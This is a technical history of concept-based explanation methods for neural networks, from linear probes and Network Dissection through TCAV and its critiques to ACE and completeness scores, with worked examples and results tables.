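# Concept-based explanation of neural networks from TCAV to large sparse dictionaries: a history of the methods and the surveys

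## What a concept-based explanation is, and what existed before 2018

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine-learning research that describes what a neural network computes in terms of ideas a person can name, such as "striped" or "beak", instead of pixels or single weights. A network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings, often many millions of numbers, are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer, so nobody has written down what any intermediate number stands for. The history of the field usually starts with TCAV, a method that tests how sensitive an image classifier is to a concept the user chooses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which appeared as a preprint in late 2017 and was published in 2018. Within seven years AI companies were extracting dictionaries of millions of candidate concepts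 from their language models. Both TCAV and these dictionaries draw on ideas that researchers had already worked out on image classifiers by the time TCAV appeared.

### Layers, activations, directions and probes

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is a useful example because much of the early work used it. It is usually trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Given a photograph, it outputs a score for each class, such as "zebra". It computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. The first five layers are convolutional, which means each has a set of filters, also called units, that slide over the picture. Each filter produces a coarse map of how strongly some pattern occurs at each place. The fifth layer, conv5, has 256 filters.

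The activation of a layer is the list of numbers it produces for one input. At a given place in the picture, conv5 produces 256 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space and specifies how much of each unit to combine. A single unit corresponds to a direction along one axis. Most methods in this field assume that a concept such as "striped" corresponds to a direction, so that the activations of striped things lie further along it than those of other things.

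*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe, the simplest tool for finding such a direction. A probe is a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), trained to predict a picture's label from the activations h of one layer. No training signal flows back into the network, so the probe measures the layer without changing it. With two labels, such as "striped" and "not striped", the probe learns a flat boundary, and the vector perpendicular to that boundary is a direction in the layer's space.

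Alain and Bengio wanted to explain why later layers are more useful for classification, even though no layer can add information about the picture that the layer before it lacked. Their answer was that the layers change how easily the information can be read out. They gave the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code, which contains the whole picture but which nobody could read quickly. In ResNet-50, a deeper classifier trained on ImageNet, the error of their probes on held-out pictures was 0.99 at the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last. They trained the probes to predict the network's own classes but noted that any other labels could be used. Researchers now probe language models in the same way. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual setup as a probe after each layer, trained to predict a simple property such as the number of lines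 in a piece of code.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in a form a linear classifier can read. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) repeats the standard objection that the network might not use the same features for its own prediction. The information might not come from training either. When Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit network before training, its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

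### What counts as a concept

In most of this literature a concept is an idea that a person can name and recognise in examples. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, give the commonest version as a notion that natural language can describe, such as "fluffy ear". Usage is looser than that, however. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found four different things under the one word, and they illustrate them with a classifier of birds:

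- A symbolic concept is an attribute that people define and label in advance, such as "beak".
- An unsupervised concept basis is a cluster of similar inputs, for instance a group of green birds, that an algorithm finds in the network's activations.
- A prototype is a training picture, or a part of one, that stands for others like it: a particular hooked beak, in the case of parrots.
- A textual concept is a piece of a written description of a class, such as "a bird with bright feathers", which a language model can supply.

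This disagreement changes what a researcher has to show. If concepts are human ideas, "beak" is a concept whether or not the network represents it, and the researcher has to find out whether it does. If concepts are clusters of inputs that the network groups together, the researcher has to find out whether people would recognise each cluster as one idea. Another definition, which Lee and colleagues quote from an earlier text by Poeta and colleagues, also requires the concept to be important for the model's decisions, so "beak" could be a concept for one classifier and not for another.

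The distinction between post hoc methods and networks that are explainable by design runs through the whole history. A post hoc method explains a trained network without changing it. A network that is explainable by design has the concepts built in during training, typically as a layer in which each unit has to predict one concept, so that the final prediction goes through the concepts. Kim and colleagues argue for post hoc methods on the practical ground that people with a well-performing model are reluctant to replace it. However, users of a post hoc method have to establish that its explanation is true of the model, and much of the later dispute in the field is about whether such explanations are.

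Methods also differ in where the concepts come from. In some, people supply concepts as labelled examples, and the method tests whether the network encodes each one. These methods can find only concepts that someone thought to label. In others, an algorithm searches the activations for recurring structure. This removes that limit, but a person must then work out what each discovered structure means, if anything. The two distinctions are independent, and researchers have tried all four combinations. Post hoc analysis with supplied concepts came first.

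### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

Before concept-based methods, the usual explanation of an image classifier was a saliency map, a picture that marks how much each input pixel mattered for the classification. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, which measures how much the "zebra" score, for example, would change if each pixel changed slightly. Variants such as Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produce cleaner and more convincing pictures.

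Kim and colleagues had two complaints about these maps. First, each map explains a single photograph, so anyone who wants to know how the classifier treats zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. Second, the user can't choose which concepts a map picks out. The ears may be brighter in one cat's map than in another's, but the maps don't measure how important ears are to the class "cat". In Kim and colleagues' experiment with human subjects, the maps also failed to convey what the model relied on. Poeta and colleagues describe the difficulty as knowing where the influential pixels are without knowing what about them matters. A bright patch on the zebra's flank doesn't show whether the model used the stripes, the colour or the outline, because all three are in the same place.

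Another worry was that some maps had little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018), co-written by Been Kim, TCAV's first author, tested this on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. It replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, block by block from the output down to the input, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that explains what the model has learned should change a great deal. The plain gradient did, and so did GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and its hybrid with GradCAM showed no change, however many blocks were randomised. Some methods fell in between. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible through several blocks of randomisation, although the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once.

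In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise, and Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. They also compared the failing methods with an edge detector, a classical filter that uses no model or training data but produces output much like a saliency map. A person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will readily assume it is why the network answered "bird".

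Later papers have disputed how much the test can establish. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained and an untrained network may both rightly produce a map of the digit. They built tasks without this confound, such as pairs of photographs side by side where only one determines the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise scores very well on the test, since two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also showed that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. When they instead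 measured how the prediction changed as they blurred the regions a map ranked highest, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient.

These replies seem to rule out the test as a way of ranking methods, but they weaken it much less as a warning, since the critics accept that an explanation has to depend on the model it explains. The test remains in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier. It was a secondary motive for concept-based explanation, since, as Poeta and colleagues observe, even a perfectly robust saliency map would still be an explanation in terms of pixels.

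### Network Dissection: one unit, one concept

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic attempt to name the internal parts of a classifier, and it worked on single units. It assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, most of them pixel by pixel.

1. Feed every Broden image to the network and record the activation map of each unit.
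2. For each unit k, find the threshold T that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the data set.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and keep the regions above T. This gives a mask M of the places where the unit is most active.
4. Compare M with the mask L that people drew for a concept c, using intersection over union: IoU(k, c) = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, with both sums running over the images.
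5. If the score exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept. If several concepts qualify, keep the best.

A layer's interpretability is then measured by the number of different concepts its units detect. The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each exceed it if they share eight pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also had people judge the labels. Among the conv5 units that human annotators had been able to describe, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had few labels for what those units respond to. A unit that responds to something absent from Broden scores badly even if its meaning is clear.

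Their most consequential experiment tested whether individual units are more interpretable than random mixtures of units. Earlier work had reported that the mixtures looked just as meaningful, which would make naming units arbitrary. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and applied a random rotation, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old ones. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the network's accuracy can stay exactly the same, but the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%. The longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), likewise concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than expected of an arbitrary basis.

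### Net2Vec: concepts as combinations of units

Units beat random directions, but they are not necessarily the best directions available. In *Net2Vec*, which appeared about two months after the TCAV preprint, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued that a layer has far fewer units than there are concepts a network may need, so at least some concepts must be spread over several units. They kept Broden and the thresholded maps of Network Dissection, but for each concept they learned a weight for every unit in the layer, added up the weighted maps and passed the sum through a sigmoid function to predict the concept's region. The weights form a vector with one entry per unit, and so define a direction. For comparison, they picked the best single unit for each concept on the training images, then scored both the weighted combination and the single unit on images held back from training. A second version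 predicted only whether the concept occurred anywhere in the image.

The combinations won for most concepts. This is the share of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best single unit of AlexNet:

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's region | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting its presence | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

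Many of the exceptions look like training failures. Of the 133 concepts for which a single conv5 unit did better at detecting presence, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. The number of units needed depends on the concept and the task. For marking regions, performance peaked at about 8 units for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

Single units also responded to several concepts. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person might still call a single idea, but around 15% of first-layer units were each the best available match for at least 20 concepts. A unit with a good overall score could also miss its concept in many individual images because its activation never reached the threshold. Researchers who followed the custom of illustrating a unit with its most strongly activating images would not see these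 misses.

This is compatible with the rotation experiment. For about 82% of the concepts, the weights that Fong and Vedaldi learned in conv5 correlated significantly with how well each unit did alone, so the combinations rely on the units that Network Dissection would have picked and add others. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses Network Dissection and Net2Vec as baselines, along with a version of Net2Vec restricted to 16 units.

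Fong and Vedaldi represented concepts as vectors and compared them. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when the weights were learned by marking the concept's region in an image, but "muzzle" and "paw" when they were learned by detecting whether the concept was present. The direction found for a concept therefore depends on the task used to find it. They also added and subtracted vectors, and found that "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky". The similarity was only 0.17, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, so this result is suggestive at best.

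Neither method measures whether the classifier's answer depends on the concept. A vector for "striped" may correctly identify every stripe in Broden even if the "zebra" score depends on something else. Testing for this dependence requires measuring how the output changes as activations move in the vector's direction, which Kim and colleagues did by taking the derivative of the class score in that direction.

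## TCAV (2018): testing whether a model uses a concept the user names

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, measures how a classifier's score for a class changes when the activations in one layer move slightly towards a concept. The user defines the concept with example pictures. These can come from outside the model's training data, so someone can test "striped" on a classifier with no such label. Kim and colleagues wanted people with little knowledge of machine learning to be able to run such tests and get one number for a whole class.

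### From example pictures to a score

Suppose the question is whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras.

1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures as counterexamples.
2. Choose a layer, feed both sets to the network and record the activations f(x) that the layer produces for each picture x.
3. Train a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector v that is perpendicular to its boundary, points to the striped side and has length 1 is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" in that layer.
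4. For each zebra picture, compute the directional derivative of the zebra score along the CAV: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here h is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer up to the zebra score, and ∇h is the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's activations.
5. Count the zebra pictures for which S(x) is above zero and divide by the number of zebra pictures. This share is the TCAV score.

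Suppose a layer has only two units, and its activations average (5, 4) for the striped pictures and (1, 1) for the random ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the vector of length 1 in that direction is (0.8, 0.6). If the two sets form round clusters of similar spread, a linear classifier will find roughly this direction. Some later versions of TCAV skip the classifier and use the difference of the averages. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite a comparison in which this was about 46 times faster on average.

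If the gradient of the zebra score for one zebra picture is (0.3, −0.1), a small rise in the first unit's activation raises the score and a small rise in the second's lowers it. Then S = 0.3 × 0.8 + (−0.1) × 0.6 = 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. This is positive, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. For another picture, with gradient (−0.2, 0.1), S = −0.16 + 0.06 = −0.10, so the same step lowers the score. If the class has 100 pictures and S is positive for 83 of them, the TCAV score is 0.83.

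The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S. If S were 0.001 for those 83 pictures and −5 for the other 17, the score would still be 0.83. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead, and some later papers do. The choice of layer also matters. In many classifiers, each class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so the gradient there is the same for every picture and a single CAV can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1. Scores in between come from earlier layers or from averaging over several CAVs.

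### The significance test and relative CAVs

A linear classifier can find some boundary between almost any two sets of pictures, so even a "concept" made up of random photographs yields a CAV and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different set of random counterexamples each time, and apply a two-sided t-test to the scores. The null hypothesis is a score of 0.5, as expected from a direction unrelated to the class, and a Bonferroni correction halves the usual significance threshold. In one layer of the classifier GoogleNet, "dotted" received a high score for zebras, but the concept failed the test. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a variant that compares the scores with those of random concepts instead of with a fixed 0.5.

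The test checks whether an effect is consistent, so even a small effect can pass. Suppose the 500 scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, so t is about 3.4. The concept passes easily, although it pushes barely more than half of the pictures towards the class. Repetition also can't correct a fault in the concept's examples, because only the random pictures change from run to run.

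Wenkmann and Garreau asked how many random pictures and how many runs are enough. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and found the same in experiments on images, tables, text and multimodal data. The TCAV score may still vary between runs. If S is zero for some picture under the CAV that the runs converge to, the sign of S in any one run depends on the small remaining error, however large N is. Averaging the score over s runs reduces its variance as 1/s. They warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A score from a single run therefore seems to deserve very little weight.

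Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To separate them, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on one concept against others instead of against random pictures. For a relative CAV of stripes, the positive set contains striped textures and the negative set contains dotted and meshed ones. Anything the images have in common, such as being close-ups of a pattern, should then largely cancel out. Relative scores are useful for finding which of several concepts matters most, but, as Yeh and colleagues note, they are less suited to deciding whether a concept matters at all.

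### The experiments of 2018

Kim and colleagues first checked by eye that CAVs matched their labels. They ranked pictures by how closely each picture's activations aligned with a CAV. Among pictures of stripes, the top three for the "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, and among pictures of neckties, the top three for the "model women" CAV showed women wearing neckties. They also started from a random image and changed it until it activated a CAV as strongly as possible. The results for "knitted texture" and two breeds of dog resembled what the labels described.

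They then applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception V3, mostly with relative CAVs. Many results were as expected. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others pointed to biases in the data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a particular race, which confirmed quantitatively what an earlier study had noticed by inspection. No one had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures of each concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested.

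The influence of concepts also varied between layers in a sensible way. Textures such as stripes already had an influence in earlier layers, while the race concept had a stronger influence close to the output. Similarly, the linear classifiers were accurate for colours throughout the network, but their accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers.

Most of these findings confirmed what people already believed, so they could not show whether TCAV would be right where nobody knew the answer. To test this, Kim and colleagues built a data set with an approximate ground truth. It had three classes, zebra, cab and cucumber, and each picture had a word written at the bottom. A noise setting p controlled how often a random word replaced the correct one. At p = 0 every cab had the caption "cab", and at p = 0.3 the caption was wrong for 30% of the pictures. They trained four networks at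 different noise levels and tested each on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on the captions would do badly.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became noisier, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. This is good evidence that TCAV scores reflect which concepts a network uses, though the case was rather easy because the two concepts occupied separate parts of the image and the experimenters knew there were only two candidates.

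The human-subject study of saliency maps used two of these networks, the ones with 0% and 100% noise. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, looked at pictures with maps from one of two saliency methods and rated how important the image and the caption were to the model. The workers correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one method's maps gave the right impression, the other's did not.

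The 2018 comparison is slightly uneven because it compares people's interpretations of saliency maps with TCAV scores that no participant had to interpret. Yeh and colleagues, including Been Kim, later wrote that people almost always identified the right concept when shown TCAV scores. The 2018 paper doesn't describe that part of the study, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this result.

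The last experiment used a model that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that threatens sight, from 0 (no disease) to 4. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 had a fairly high score. The model often graded level 1 cases as level 2, so the score suggested a reason for a known error. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1, but TCAV by itself offers no way to do so.

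Kim and colleagues suggested identifying concepts automatically, without a user to supply them, as future work, and the first method to attempt this appeared in 2019. In an appendix, they describe altering a picture of noise until the network classified it as a zebra. Its pattern of TCAV scores differed from that of real zebras. They imagined "a dictionary of concepts" with the usual scores for each class, so that an unusual pattern would raise an alarm. People would supply the concepts in this dictionary, whereas an algorithm learns the entries of the later sparse dictionaries.

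### Sensitivity and causal effect

A high TCAV score shows that the class score rises along the CAV. It doesn't follow that putting the concept into a picture, or taking it out, would change the model's answer. Been Kim co-wrote an early statement of this objection. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

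CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where E is the average over images I. The expression do(C = 1) means that someone puts the concept into the image and leaves everything else as it was. To find the effect of "male" on a classifier of doctors, for example, one would ideally replace every male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and the same position.

In their simplest demonstration, a network classified pictures of a single coloured bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, but the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

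Goyal and colleagues also varied how strongly the concept correlated with the class, in the bar images and in photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. Because they controlled how the pictures were made, they could calculate the concept's true effect. The fourth column gives an estimate for cases where this is impossible, made with a generative network they trained to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept.

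| Task | Concept's frequency in the two classes | True effect | Estimate | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Bathroom or shower | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Bathroom or shower | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Bathroom or shower | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

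The two measures are on different scales, which accounts for some of the gap. CaCE is the average change in the output, while TCAV is the fraction of pictures with a positive derivative, so a tiny influence in a consistent direction is enough for a score of 1.0. Within each task in the table, the TCAV scores rank the networks in the same order as the true effects. But a user who tests a single network has no other network's score for comparison, and could easily take 0.76 as a sign that colour matters when it has no effect.

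Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class probably distorted TCAV's results. This could happen if, for example, most of the green concept examples are vertical bars. A classifier that separates them from the rest would then learn about vertical bars as well as green, and moving along the resulting CAV would raise the score for "vertical". In that case, using equal numbers of examples in both orientations would help.

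The generative network is a more general fix, and it also works on models whose internals are inaccessible. However, it learns from data with the same correlations, so it may draw a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues proposed checking that the estimated effect of the class label is large and that of a random label is close to zero. They acknowledge that an estimate may pass both checks and still be wrong. A second version of their method, which starts from real pictures, estimated an effect of 0.30 for the bars whose true effect was 0.58. The definition also assumes that one can change a concept without changing any others, which may be impossible when two concepts exclude each other.

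### Concepts that no single direction separates

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate a concept's examples from the counterexamples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argued that there is no reason to expect this, because nobody trained the network on the concept's labels. They gave the example of a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. It could place tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, which is all the classifier needs. But tigers and zebras are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. "Striped" therefore has no single direction, even though the network keeps striped and plain animals in distinct clusters.

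They instead represent a concept as a region. They use a kernel, a function that grows as two points get closer, to measure how close a new activation is to the positive examples and to the negative ones. A classifier built on this kernel can draw a curved boundary, or several separate ones, and the space on the positive side is the concept activation region. They replace the TCAV score with the TCAR score, the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region.

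The regions classified new examples considerably better than CAVs did, especially in the later layers. In the last hidden layer, Crabbé and van der Schaar then compared both scores with the share of each class that really has the concept according to human labels. The correlations were:

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
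| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

On the bird images, TCAV linked yellow wings to American crows, which don't have them. Crabbé and van der Schaar's comparison favours TCAR, however. The TCAR score measures how often the concept occurs in a class, as far as one can tell from the activations, and doesn't use the class score. If a network encoded the colour of a bar without using it, 90% of the vertical bars could fall in the region for "green", and the TCAR score would be about 0.9. A region therefore better shows whether the network represents a concept, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that concept, which is what TCAV was designed to test.

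It is also unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report in *Explaining Explainability* that the linear classifiers behind CAVs are typically 80–95% accurate. Crabbé and van der Schaar themselves used a linear boundary to look for prostate cancer grades in a network that predicts deaths from the disease, and it identified the grades with 90–100% accuracy. Their objection still shows that a CAV can fail even when the concept is well encoded, so a poor linear classifier isn't evidence that the network lacks the concept.

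### Dependence on the example pictures

TCAV defines a concept only by the examples the user supplies. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of examples matters. For one scene classifier, they learned CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts reasonably well on held-out pictures from their own collection. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08, which corresponds to nearly a right angle. For "rock" it was slightly negative.

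In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two directions can both separate the same concept and still differ. The derivative along one is then a poor guide to the derivative along the other, so the choice of collection could change TCAV's result. Other methods also depended on the collection. Of 123 units that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with Network Dissection, 60 received very different labels from the two collections, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other. They recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data, but concede that few collections have concept labels.

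Nicolson and colleagues found that the counterexamples matter as well. In a classifier of skin lesions, the choice of negative set substantially changed what a CAV meant. They also describe three properties that can make a correct calculation misleading:

- CAVs for one concept in different layers do not have equivalent effects on the model, so a TCAV score applies to a layer and not to the model as a whole.
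- A CAV may encode related concepts along with its own. If it represents "red" as well as "striped", the score for stripes will include the effect of red.
- A CAV may depend on position. TCAV joins the maps of a convolutional layer into one long vector, with separate entries for the left and the right of the picture, so examples with stripes on the left can yield a CAV for "stripes on the left".

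Nicolson and colleagues recommend a check for each of these: computing CAVs in several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts, and looking at how the CAV varies across the image. They don't conclude that people should abandon CAVs. For instance, researchers can use one CAV for stripes on the left and another for stripes on the right to test whether the model treats stripes the same wherever they are.

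An attacker can also manipulate the example pictures. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that small changes to the concept pictures can reverse the result, making stripes appear unimportant for zebras or corgis important for honeycombs, although the model is unchanged. Changes designed for one network often worked on another. The attacker needs access to the pictures, which is more plausible because many researchers reuse the same few public collections.

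Random noise in the concept pictures also lowered the scores, which is perhaps more worrying for ordinary users. In one layer, a version of the score that uses magnitudes fell from 0.90 to 0.62 for stripes and zebras. Brown and Kvinge mainly call for better security around the examples. Wenkmann and Garreau report an earlier partial fix, a 2020 method called Adversarial CAV. It adds small disturbances to the concept examples during training, which makes the resulting vectors more stable. They also describe pattern-based CAVs, which are less sensitive to noise. These look for the direction that best tracks how strongly the concept is present, instead of the one that best separates two sets.

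### Which concepts to use, and how many

Ramaswamy and colleagues raised two further problems that affect concept-based explanations in general. One is that the concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are used to explain. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the model first recognises the bed and infers the bedroom from it. If so, beds should be easier to learn than bedrooms. They tested learnability with linear classifiers on the features of a standard network, using average precision adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the labelled collection behind Network Dissection, and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers use them to explain. One method explained "bathroom" (43.3%) by toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%) and three concepts that were even harder to learn.

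They therefore doubt that such explanations are correct, and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. The argument isn't conclusive, because a network could combine several unreliable signs of a bathroom into a reliable answer. But it does mean that anyone who offers such an explanation should first show that the model can detect the concept.

The other problem is that a person can take in only so many concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and gave some of them explanations that were weighted lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants had to mark which concepts were present in a picture and guess which of four classes the model had predicted. With 8 concepts, they spotted 72% of those present and spent a median of 17 seconds on each picture. With 32, they spotted 57% and spent a median of 46 seconds. Another group saw only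 example pictures for each class and guessed the model's prediction correctly 60% of the time, compared with 63–65% for the groups given concepts. When asked how many concepts they would prefer, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64, the largest number offered.

From this Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts. The limit rests mostly on the participants' stated preferences, since their accuracy at guessing the model's answer hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The participants also had little experience with machine learning, and the paper acknowledges that developers debugging a model might accept longer lists. The limit applies to how many concepts one explanation can show a person, so a researcher can still test thousands with TCAV and report the few that matter. But this works only if the important concepts were among those tested. As Yeh and colleagues point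 out, several concepts may each have some relation to the prediction while the main one is missing, and TCAV scores do not show this.

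## From ACE to CRAFT (2019–2023): finding concepts without labels

TCAV tests whether a model uses a concept that the user supplies. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which instead looks for the concepts the model uses. ACE takes a trained classifier and some pictures of one class, and returns groups of image pieces ranked by importance.

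Ghorbani and colleagues thought a concept would be hard to define precisely, so they listed three properties a discovered concept should have. Its examples should mean something to people, they should resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should be necessary for the model's correct predictions.

### ACE: clustering pieces of pictures

These are the steps, with the settings for Inception-V3:

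1. Take 50 pictures of a class and cut each into segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Do this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per picture, to capture whole objects, their parts, and textures.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the rest of the frame with grey, and record the activations in one of the later layers.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters settle.
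4. Keep only the 40 segments closest to each centre. Then drop clusters that have few members or whose segments come from only a few pictures.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept's examples.

The 50 pictures yield 7,250 segments, and step 4 keeps at most 1,000 of them. Ghorbani and colleagues discard the rest because automatic segmentation produces many meaningless segments, and because a patch of grass that appears behind only one police van has little to do with the class. Step 3 assumes that people see pictures with similar activations in the later layers as similar, an assumption for which they cite earlier work.

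About 30 people took part in two tests of whether ACE's concepts were coherent and meaningful. In the first, they had to find the one image out of six that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Each figure comes from 15 questions, and both are too close to 100% to show which set was more coherent. In the second test, participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and 95.6% of the time they picked the concept as more meaningful. They also described it in one word, and on average 56% gave the most frequent word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People could therefore see that the segments belonged together more easily than they could agree on what the segments had in common.

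To check how important the concepts were, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from 1,000 new pictures, starting with those that had the highest TCAV scores. Removing the top five made the network misclassify over 80% of the pictures it had got right, while keeping only those five preserved about 80% of its original accuracy. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to the class, so the arrangement of the parts seems to matter little for some classes.

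ACE discovered some concepts that a user might not have tested. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey. For "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats. ACE sometimes found more concepts than a person would, such as separate ones for wavy, calm and shiny sea. It is unclear whether the network represents these separately or the clustering split one concept into three.

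### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

ACE ranks the concepts it finds, but ten concepts with high scores may still account for little of what the model does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed measuring how much of the model's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available. Their completeness score for a set of concept vectors c₁, …, cₘ is

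η = (max over g of P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a).

Here f is the whole model, y is the correct label, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. The concept scores v(x) measure how closely each part of the input aligns with each concept vector, with low values set to zero. A small network g learns to turn these scores back into activations, and h, the unchanged rest of the model, makes its prediction from those activations. If a model with 50 classes is 90% accurate and predictions from the concept scores alone are 70% accurate, then η = (0.70 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.77.

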